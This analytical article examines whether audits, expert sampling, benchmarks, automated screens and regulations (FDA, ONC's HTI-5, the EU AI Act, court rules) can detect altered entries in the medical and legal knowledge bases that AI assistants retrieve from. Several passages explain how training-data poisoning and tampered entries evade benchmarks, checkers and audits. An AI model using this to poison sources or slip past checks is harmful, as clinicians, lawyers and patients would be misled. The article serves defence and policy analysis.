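SOC 2 audits don't check whether the content of a knowledge base is correct. No criterion requires the auditor to compare a dose with the trial behind it or a headnote with the court's opinion, and few accountants would be qualified to do so. The closest category is processing integrity, which covers whether processing is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized". Companies can leave it out, because an auditor may report on any one of SOC 2's five categories alone. If they include it, the auditor measures their systems against what they have promised customers. A company that had promised only to load publishers' files within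 a day could pass even if it loaded an altered file, as long as it did so on time.

An auditor would also accept a false entry that went through the proper steps. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the opioid alert, so an auditor looking for an approval would have found one.

OpenEvidence's *Trust Center* reports a type 2 audit and lists dozens of controls, none of which concerns the medical content. At least one independent person approves each system change before release, and an outside firm tries to break into the network and application every year. The company also restores its backups at least once a year to validate their integrity. This test checks that the backups work, but it would not detect a guideline that someone had altered before the backup.

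*Lexis+ AI Security Information*, a 2025 document from LexisNexis' Canadian business, makes a broader claim, that an outside auditor examines Lexis and Lexis+ every year on all five categories, including processing integrity. Customers have to request the audit reports, but could then check whether any of the auditor's tests compared stored cases with the courts' originals.

MSECB (2026), a certification company, certified Thomson Reuters under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate covers Westlaw, CoCounsel and several other products. Its scope is the provision of AI products, "including model design, development, test, deployment and monitoring", with no mention of the editing of court decisions, so it is not evidence of how thoroughly Westlaw's editors check their work.

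### Sampling by experts

Experts can find errors that an accountant would not recognise, but they have time to read only part of a large collection. Suppose someone has altered 10 entries in a knowledge base of 1,000,000, and a publisher asks experts to read a random sample. If N is the number of entries, n the size of the sample and K the number of altered entries, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered entry is approximately

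1 − (1 − n/N)^K

The fraction n/N is the chance that any one entry is in the sample. With a sample of 1,000, each altered entry has a 99.9% chance of being left out. The chance that all ten are left out is 0.999 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 99%. The sample therefore includes one about 1% of the time. Larger samples help slowly:

| Entries in the sample | Chance of including at least one of the 10 |
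|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 65% |
| 259,000 | 95% |

At two minutes per entry, reading 259,000 entries would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

The same method is very good at finding common errors. If 1% of entries were wrong, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. A publisher can truthfully report a low error rate in its samples even with the ten altered entries in the knowledge base.

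These figures assume that experts recognise every altered entry they read. If they recognised only one in four, reading the entire collection would leave about a 6% chance of finding none of the ten altered entries. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), human reviewers flagged only 14.7% of the least conspicuous false documents, compared with 56.7% of an older kind and 7.3% of the genuine documents. The ten reviewers were language-technology researchers who rated how suspicious general-interest documents seemed, without checking the facts, so a pharmacist reading about doses might do better. But the pharmacist would still have to look up any unfamiliar dose, which takes longer than two minutes.

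A program can avoid the sampling problem by comparing all 1,000,000 entries with a trusted original, such as a signed snapshot from last month. An ordinary computer could do this quickly, and it would find all ten altered entries, but it would also flag every legitimate update. If 20,000 entries have changed since the snapshot, including the ten false ones, the publisher can first match each change to a record of who approved it, which should expose an intruder's edits.

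If an insider had approved the ten false changes, experts would have to find them among the 20,000. A random sample of about 5,200 changes would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Without the comparison to the snapshot, the sample would need 259,000 entries. Alternatively, one expert could read all 20,000 changes in about four months of work. Neither approach would find false entries that were already in the snapshot.

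Experts can also concentrate on the entries or answers most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an assistant that answers from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines and uses a second program to check each claim. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the checking program had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found 5 wrong. Of the claims that another model had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. These rates are rough because they are based on only five errors, but they suggest that disagreement between models is a good guide to where experts should look.

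All five errors were small. For example, two answers gave the threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another presented a second-tier recommendation as a top-tier one. The assistant made these errors; nobody had tampered with the guidelines. The experts could recognise the errors because they could compare the answers with the correct guideline. If someone had changed 170 to 175 in the guideline itself, the assistant's answer would have matched it.

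Vendors mostly describe checking samples of the assistant's answers, not of the knowledge base's entries. Thomson Reuters (2025) said that Westlaw's attorney editors had graded thousands of AI responses for accuracy, legal reasoning and adherence to source documents, but an answer can adhere to a source that is wrong. Elsevier's *AI evaluation in clinical decision support* describes a review of 426 AI-generated answers across a range of specialties.

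### Benchmark tests of the assistant

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way to score the answers. Wolters Kluwer has published unusually detailed benchmark results for its assistant, UpToDate Expert AI. *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care* (Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of the assistant on 1,669 clinical questions. For each question, physician editors listed what a good answer should include, such as the score at which a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs a blood thinner. The assistant gave clinically aligned information on 99.9% of more than 15,000 such points.

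Comparing the assistant's answers with a separately stored list of correct answers could catch an altered dose. If an editor had recorded the correct dose in the list before the change, the assistant's new answer would no longer match it.

A test copied from the reference would cover only a small part of it. Suppose the reference has 1,000,000 entries and each question depends on three different ones. The test would then cover about 5,000 entries, and if ten entries in the reference had been altered, the chance that the test includes at least one of them is about 5%. The company would also have to look at individual failures, because the assistant already falls short on roughly 15 of the 15,000 points, and one more would not change the published score of 99.9%.

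Dardas and colleagues also tested whether the assistant's statements came from UpToDate. Across 1,066 questions, they found that 608 of 15,681 claims (3.9%) might have come from the model's training instead. Their method wrongly flags 1% to 4% of claims, so the true figure could be close to zero. A low figure is good in ordinary use, but the test would not catch a harmful change to UpToDate itself. If someone raised a maximum dose there from 10 mg to 20 mg, and the model had learned the correct dose in training, the test would flag an answer of 10 mg and pass an answer of 20 mg.

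Wolters Kluwer's testers have also made more than 1,000 attempts to provoke bad answers. The company says this sometimes uncovers problems in UpToDate's content, which the editors then fix. Dardas and colleagues also concluded that experts judge harm better than automated scoring does. They were still developing an audit in which UpToDate's authors and section editors would review answers to users' questions. Wolters Kluwer says about 2,000 US hospitals had already signed up for the assistant by 30 April.

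Dardas and colleagues compared UpToDate Expert AI with two general-purpose models but not with other clinical assistants, because those products' terms of use restrict such comparisons. Outsiders do test some of these assistants. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenEvidence judged the urgency of patients' problems, but they did not test the library behind its advice.

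Thomson Reuters uses a similar method for CoCounsel. *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025) reports that the company's lawyers write an ideal answer to each test question, and software scores CoCounsel's answers against it several times a day. When the company was preparing to move one function to a new AI model, the software gave one of the new model's answers 1 out of 5 on every measure. Asked which medicines a patient was currently taking, the model had listed old prescriptions and left out the two current ones. Engineers changed the model's instructions and retested it until it passed.

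Frequent testing of this kind is good at finding faults in the model, because one fault usually affects many answers. In this example, fixing the model's answer to one question also fixed its answers to several others that it had been getting wrong less often. But an altered court decision might affect only one answer, to a question that nobody had included in the test.

### Normal scores from a poisoned model

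The best-known evidence that benchmarks can miss deliberate damage is about training data, not retrieval. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words), or one in every 100,000, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the original data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful responses.

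The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models. This is probably partly because the attack targeted particular medical topics, while these benchmarks cover a broad range. A benchmark on the targeted topics might have shown a difference, but a tester would have to guess which topics to test.

The experiment does not show how often a false entry in a knowledge base would mislead an assistant. But in both cases, an average over many questions can hide a fault in a few answers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that benchmark scores should not be the main sign that a medical model is safe, and recommends checking where retrieved material came from.

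*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes having experts screen all training data as impractical and prohibitively expensive. A curated drug reference is much smaller, and experts wrote it, so its publisher has a better chance of screening it in full.

### Screening answers automatically

Alber and colleagues also tried to catch the harmful answers with software that checked the model's statements against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The software flagged statements it could not confirm. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%.

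An F1 score combines two measures. Recall is the share of harmful passages that the screen catches, here 91.9%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A screen that flagged everything would have perfect recall but terrible precision, and its F1 would be low unless most passages were harmful. From the two published figures, precision must have been about 80%, so roughly one flagged passage in five was harmless. (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives 81.3%, which does not fit the other two figures.)

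Precision also depends on how common harmful passages are. If 1,000 of 2,000 passages were harmful, the screen would catch 919 of them and wrongly flag about 225 of the 1,000 harmless ones. If only 10 of 10,000 were harmful and the screen wrongly flagged harmless passages at the same rate, it would catch about 9 harmful ones and wrongly flag more than 2,200 harmless ones. The first set of numbers is only an example, and the real rate of wrong flags may have been lower, but any screen is less precise when harmful passages are rare.

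A knowledge graph is also poorly suited to catching small changes. A graph that confirms that drug A treats kidney disease might contain nothing about whether the maximum dose is 10 mg or 20 mg. The graph is also a curated knowledge base, so it needs protection from the same kinds of tampering.

Other automatic checkers compare a claim with a retrieved passage. *MedFabric* (2026) tested whether such a checker could detect false medical statements that differed from true ones by single words. The checker did badly when it was given the wrong passage. When it skipped cases where the passage was not similar enough to the question, its average F1 score on the remaining cases rose from 61.0 to 74.2, because almost all of their passages were correct. The wrong passages in this test had little to do with the question, but an altered dosing entry would be very similar to a question about that dose,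 so the checker would treat it as good evidence.

### Checking against an incomplete record

A developer can also give a checking model a list of retracted papers or replaced laws. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when the list has gaps. They used internet technical standards because the official index records which standard replaced which. For 48 replacements, they wrote answers that cited the old standard as if it were still in force, then had four models check the answers.

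Each model saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, with almost any mention of the replacement removed. In some runs it also saw a line from the official record. When that line was correct, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup in the record would have done so too. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The models did much worse on those 24 with the damaged record than with no record at all:

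| Model | Caught from the documents alone (of 24) | Caught with the damaged record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

In most of the missed cases, the model reported no problem. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three models, though the improvement for Claude was too small to rule out chance. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced.

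The test used internet standards and models that their developers have since replaced, so the exact numbers may not apply to a current legal or clinical assistant. But citators and retraction lists have many gaps of this kind. According to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*, the assistant uses Shepard's to check the status and treatment of the cases it cites. This should catch a well-documented reversal, but if Shepard's has missed the reversal, as Hellyer found it sometimes does, the check could make a wrong "still good law" more convincing.

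If an insider removed a citator's warning about a case, the text of the case would still match the court's original. The curator would detect the change only by also comparing the citator's record with an earlier copy.

### How the known incidents came to light

The incidents in medical and legal collections give some idea of which checks work in practice. The table includes accidents and unproven claims as well as deliberate changes:

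| Incident | Who brought it to light | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion's opioid alert | Federal investigators | Nearly three years on the platform |
| Raised markups at First Databank | Health funds that sued, and a whistleblower | About four years |
| The invented Varghese case in Westlaw and Lexis | A law librarian | Less than a day |
| The Georgia order that relied on invented cases | The losing party, on appeal | Until the appeal |
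| The New Jersey opinion with false quotations | Lawyers for the company in the case | 22 days |
| The CDC's new page on autism and vaccines | Journalists, after the CDC published it openly | Less than a day |
| Alleged changes to about a dozen federal court dockets | A journalist with an anonymous source | Unknown |
| Bixonimania in a medical journal | The hoax's creators and journalists | 16 months |
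| Court pages altered by a joke browser extension | The nonprofit that runs the archive | Unknown |
| Retracted trials in a Cochrane review | An automated check for retracted papers | Unknown |

Only the last row clearly involves a routine check of the content, an automatic comparison with a list. Free Law Project may have found the altered court pages through a routine check or because somebody happened to see "Drumpf". No security audit, random sample or benchmark test uncovered any of the incidents in the table.

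The people who found the others usually had a particular reason to look. The losing party in Georgia wanted a new hearing, the health funds had been paying too much for drugs, and the librarian was following a case that was already famous.

The two alleged money-making schemes lasted for years, and the evidence came from company emails, contracts and internal presentations. An auditor who only compares files cannot demand such documents the way investigators and litigants can.

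The table omits undiscovered cases, which matter most for judging whether audits work. Such a table is more likely to include conspicuous errors than subtle ones, and errors that led to a lawsuit than errors that harmed a few patients in different hospitals. It is probably also missing some successes of routine audits, because a publisher whose editors find an altered dose can correct it without telling anyone. The ten incidents therefore cannot show how common subtle manipulation is. They are consistent both with it being very rare and with audits missing most of it.

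A publisher that planted errors in a private copy of its knowledge base to test its assistant could also ask its usual reviewers to check that copy. If they found 15 of 100 planted errors, the publisher would know that they miss most errors of that kind.

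## What regulators and courts require about sources

Most existing rules require software makers to describe their sources, or professionals to check what they rely on. Very few require proof that a stored copy matches the original. One that does is the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, which applies to official online laws in some states. Nobody requires publishers to test their reviewers with planted errors.

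| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks about sources | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on medical devices | Makers of clinical software | To stay exempt, the software must let doctors review the basis for its advice | The software counts as a device, and the FDA can act against its sale |
| US certification of health-record software | Developers that want the certificate | Until 28 December 2026, facts about where each tool came from | The developer can lose the certificate |
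| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems | Good training data, and protection against outside attackers | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Court rules on filings | Whoever signs the document | A reasonable check of the law it cites | Fines and other sanctions |
| Professional conduct rules | Lawyers | A check of AI output that suits the task | Discipline, up to losing the licence to practise |

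### When clinical software escapes device regulation

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress made an exception for some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exception. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

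1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

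A program that matches a patient's diagnosis to current guidelines on high blood pressure could meet all four conditions. A program that measures a nodule on a scan fails the condition on images. A sepsis alarm fails the last two conditions, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

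Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options fails the condition on judgement. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

### What the FDA expects of a source

The condition on medical information is the most relevant to the quality of a knowledge base, and the 2026 guidance keeps the FDA's 2022 wording for it. Besides guidelines and peer-reviewed research, the condition allows other information if it is "similarly independently verified and validated". Such information must be accurate, reliable and supported by evidence, and must not omit anything material.

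The guidance does not say who should check the entries, how, or how often, although it seems to require that every entry be checked. The word "similarly" also implies that published studies and guidelines already meet the standard. A software maker could therefore load a society's guideline without checking its doses again. If someone later changed 10 mg to 20 mg in the maker's copy, the entry would still look like a clinical guideline.

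The guidance also refers to "well-understood and accepted sources". According to a footnote, these reflect knowledge widely recognised in medicine or science and supported by evidence. They can include textbooks and reference material from accredited medical institutions, government agencies and professional organisations. The CDC's revised page on autism and vaccines would be a hard case, because a government agency issued it but the main medical bodies reject it.

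One of the FDA's examples comes close to requiring software makers to know where their information came from. It describes software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The software would be a regulated device if it used information that nobody could verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. But knowing that a guideline came from a cardiology society does not prove that the stored copy still matches the one the society issued.

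Another footnote could do more to expose an altered copy. It says that software recommending prescription drugs should use up-to-date information, display the source prominently and give users a way to get the current version. For warnings about drug interactions, it suggests a direct link to a trusted source. If an intruder had changed only the assistant's index, a doctor who followed the link would see the correct text, unless it led back to the assistant's own copy.

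The FDA gives DailyMed as an example of a trusted source for drug labels, but manufacturers' files can appear there before anyone else has checked them. A reader who follows the assistant's link to DailyMed could still spot a change made in the assistant's index, but not a mistake in the manufacturer's file.

For the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that software identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. The software should also describe in plain language how it reaches its recommendations and how the maker tested them, and tell the doctor about "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". The agency seems to mean patient data, because in its example of a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure, the software reports whether any expected data were missing from the patient's record. The guidance contains no recommendation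 for a similar warning when a guideline in the index no longer matches the original.

The guidance warns about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The risk is greater in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition on independent review. Extra time helps a doctor who can compare the answer with another source, but it helps much less if the altered entry is the only source available.

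The guidance is not binding, and makers can meet the conditions in the law in other ways. If their software fails a condition, it is a device, and selling it without any required permission is illegal. The FDA can send a warning letter or ask a court to stop the sales. The health secretary can also bring an exempt type of software back under regulation, after a public comment period, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

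These remedies suit a badly designed product better than a tampered one. The legal exemption depends on what the software is *intended* to do, and an intruder who doubles a dose in the knowledge base does not change the maker's intention, so the software would probably remain exempt.

Regulating a clinical assistant as a medical device would add some protection. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected devices that need FDA review have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, along with a list of the device's software components. These requirements could help keep intruders out of an index. But the list covers only software, so it would not show which guidelines the index contains or whether anyone has changed them.

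### The labels on health-record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. This gives ONC considerable influence over decision-support tools that the FDA does not regulate.

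ONC first asked for information about the sources of decision support in 2012, according to Federal Register (2025), which contains its proposal for the latest changes. A 2024 rule known as HTI-1 expanded these "source attributes", and developers had to comply from January 2025. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) gives the number for each kind of tool:

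| Kind of tool | Example | Number of attributes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based: people write the rules from research or guidelines | A reminder to check kidney function before prescribing a drug | 13 | The citation, developer, funding source, release and revision dates, and use of certain patient data, such as race and date of birth |
| Predictive: a model learns patterns from data | A score for the risk of sepsis | 31 | The developer and funder, intended use, known risks, training data, test results, and plans for maintenance and monitoring |

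The longer list is often called a model card. Developers of predictive tools also had to analyse and manage the risks.

A developer had to supply this information only for tools it provided as part of its certified software. If a doctor opened a separate assistant in a web browser, the maker of the hospital's record software did not have to disclose anything about it.

The attributes described a tool but did not prove that its contents were intact. A reminder could cite the right guideline while using a threshold that somebody had changed. An intruder could also change a rule without updating its revision date.

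Disclosure of funding also depends on the developer's honesty. The 2012 rules already required certified software to let users see who had funded developing a decision-support rule, but doctors using Practice Fusion did not learn that an opioid maker had paid for its pain alert.

### What HTI-5 removes

On 26 October 2026, ONC released *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), its final deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. The rule removes model cards and risk-management duties for predictive tools starting 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change. Developers must comply with the old requirements until then.

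ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revising seven, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described this as a significant retreat, but ONC did not retreat on model cards.

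Published accounts leave it unclear whether developers must still disclose the 13 attributes for evidence-based tools. The old regulation listed these in the same paragraph as the 31 attributes for predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists that whole paragraph as eliminated, along with the one on access to the attributes. If that is right, developers no longer have to disclose the citation, funding source or revision date of a rule-based alert, which ends a requirement dating from 2012. However, Pennic says the change removes duties for *predictive* tools, and Nonalgorithmic mentions only the 31 attributes. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the decision-support criterion for revision, not removal, so ONC always meant to keep part of it. A hospital that uses the list of 13 should check the amended regulation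 before assuming that its vendor must still provide it.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires software to let users give feedback on evidence-based alerts. This requirement probably remains, because Pennic does not list its paragraph as removed. The hospital can then export a record of each alert, what the user did, and the date and place. If doctors suddenly started rejecting an alert after an update, this record could show when the problem began. It would be less likely to reveal a small change, partly because doctors already ignore most drug-interaction alerts.

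### ONC's reasons and the replies

According to Reed Smith, ONC said at the proposal stage that nobody had shown that model cards were clinically useful, and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC based its final decision on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

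HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, although that figure covers the whole rule, not just the model cards. The national coordinator, Tom Keane, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, said it was still evaluating the rule but expected several changes to help developers and health care providers.

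Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model cards. Some commenters argued that ONC had misjudged who read them. A doctor might never open a model card, but a hospital's purchasing and safety teams could use it to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare its performance with the vendor's promises. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That rule requires health care providers to look for discrimination in the tools they use, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether a guideline is genuine.

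ONC is probably right that few clinicians read the cards, but this does not address the point about hospital committees. The loss to the integrity of a knowledge base is modest, because a model card described the data a model was trained on, and the list did not require developers to record each change to the documents an assistant retrieves.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. Hospitals could also use these contracts to ask for a log of changes to the knowledge base, which the federal rule never required.

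ONC can enforce the remaining duties by ordering a developer to correct a problem, or by suspending or terminating its certificate. If a developer lost its certificate, hospitals would have a strong financial reason to buy other software.

The security rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to protect electronic patient information from improper alteration. ONC's certification programme has also included a test in which software uses a hash to check that patient information has not changed on the way from another system. Neither requirement covers clinical guidelines, because they are not patient information. A hospital could therefore have a legal duty to protect a patient's recorded weight but no equivalent duty to protect the table used to calculate a dose from that weight.

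### Which assistants the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether an assistant is high-risk depends on what its maker intends it for, so similar software can fall on either side of the line:

| Use | High-risk? | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Software that informs treatment decisions, if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
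| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping a judge to research facts and law, or apply the law to a case | Usually | 2 December 2027 |
| Legal research for a law firm | No | None |
| A simple search of medical journals | Usually not | None |

The duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

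EU device law generally requires an outside assessment of medical device software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions. An assistant that suggests treatments to doctors could therefore be high-risk in the EU even if it is exempt in the United States.

For courts, the act covers systems that judges use, or that others use on their behalf. It exempts tools that do only preparatory work and pose no significant risk, and its introductory text gives indexing and searching files as examples. The maker of a case-law search tool might claim this exemption, but it would be harder to claim for an assistant that also explains what the cases mean.

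### What the AI Act says about poisoning

Under Article 10, which covers data governance, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must also have suitable procedures for collecting the data, and these must take its origin into account.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is stricter than anything in the American rules, but it probably doesn't cover documents that an assistant only retrieves. The act defines training data as data used to fit a model's adjustable parameters. Adding a guideline to an index doesn't change those parameters, so the guideline isn't training data unless the developer also trains a model on it. Some companies, including OpenEvidence, both index papers and train models on them, so Article 10 could apply to the copy of a paper used for training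 but not to the copy in the index.

A retrieved passage fits better under "input data", which the act defines as data a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. Companies and public bodies that use a high-risk system must ensure the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control it. A hospital that loads its own guidelines into an assistant might have this duty. But a dosing entry with one digit changed is still relevant to a question about that dose, so the hospital could meet the standard without noticing the error.

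The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, which the act describes as manipulation of the *training* data set.

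The general duty to resist outsiders should still cover an intruder who changes a dose in an index. The article also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which might include a false passage. It is less clear whether the article covers someone who publishes a false paper and waits for a curator to copy it, because that person doesn't break into anything.

The duty in Article 15 of the AI Act to resist interference by outsiders would not protect against authorised editors, like those behind Practice Fusion's alert. A European company with a similar arrangement might break other laws, but it would not necessarily breach this duty.

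The act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must record which reference database the system used. The act does not explicitly require this of clinical or judicial assistants, but their logs must help to identify risks. A regulator could argue that this means recording which version of a guideline an answer relied on, though a maker could also reasonably read the act as making this optional.

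Companies that supply or use the AI system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies). A medical society that only publishes a guideline has no duty to sign it or to tell every assistant about a correction. The duties have not yet taken effect, so no court has ruled on how far they apply to the collections that assistants retrieve from.

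### What lawyers have to check

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge used this rule to impose a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm for submitting invented cases. The rule does not mention AI, but the signer has the same duty whether a false citation comes from a chatbot or a colleague.

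In 2026 Florida adopted a rule specifically about verifying citations. The rule makes the duty to verify more explicit, but it still falls on the people who file documents in court, not on the company whose database supplied the case.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512*, issued in July 2024, applies the profession's ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the capabilities and limits of the tools they use. Before submitting AI-assisted work to a court, they must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors. The opinion is advisory, but state disciplinary bodies enforce their own versions of the rules it applies.

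The amount of checking the opinion requires varies by task. For instance, a lawyer using software to summarise many contracts could first test it on a smaller group of them, and might then not have to read every contract. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking than a general one, especially if the lawyer has had good experience with it.

That advice is sensible for hallucinations, which testing and experience can reveal, but it works less well for altered sources. A lawyer trusts an established legal database because it has given correct answers for years. Those answers are weak evidence that an entry somebody changed last week is correct. The advice could therefore lead lawyers to check least where a false entry would look most believable.

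These duties are also much easier to apply to invented cases than to real ones that contain errors. A lawyer who looked up the error-filled New Jersey opinion before its withdrawal would have found a genuine opinion. To find the mistakes, the lawyer would have had to read the cases it cited. A court might well decide that a reasonable inquiry does not require that.

It would be fair to excuse the lawyer in such a case, but none of these rules then requires anyone else to correct the database. A lawyer who finds an altered decision must not rely on it in court and can report it to the publisher. The rules do not require the publisher to investigate, restore the text or tell other subscribers.

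### Guidance to judges

The federal courts' administrative office sent judges interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, shortly after two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings. The guidance advises courts not to delegate central judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that anyone who uses AI, or approves its use, independently verify all AI output, and it reminds judges that they remain accountable for the work.

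Similar guidance for judges in England and Wales tells them to check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. It also warns that these tools are a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently.

Neither document imposes a penalty. If a judge relies on a false authority, the losing party can ask for a correction or appeal, as the wife did in the Georgia divorce case. For serious failures, someone can also file a misconduct complaint.

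A judge who follows the guidance will usually verify a case on Westlaw, Lexis or the court's own system. This is a good check on a chatbot's answer, but it reveals a faulty database copy only if the judge compares that copy with one from another source, which the guidance does not specifically require.

### Lawsuits over faulty references

People harmed by a false entry might sue the publisher, but American courts have often protected publishers of general reference books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick wild ones, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer responsible without proof of carelessness. It also found that the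 publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate.

The same court has treated aviation charts differently. Jeppesen turned government flight procedures into charts that it published for pilots approaching an airport. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), which followed a fatal crash in Alaska, the court upheld Jeppesen's liability for a defective chart. Jeppesen argued that it had accurately reproduced the government's procedure. The court rejected this defence, noting that the company could detect errors and ask for corrections.

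In *Winter*, the court said a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. The court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

A drug compendium's articles resemble a medical textbook, but its dosing tables are more like a pilot's chart because they feed directly into prescribing software. If courts treated those tables like Jeppesen's charts, a publisher could be liable even for faithfully copying a manufacturer's mistake, and would have a strong reason to check labels before using them. But these decisions rest on state law, and other courts may disagree. A patient would also have to discover the false dose and prove that it caused the injury.
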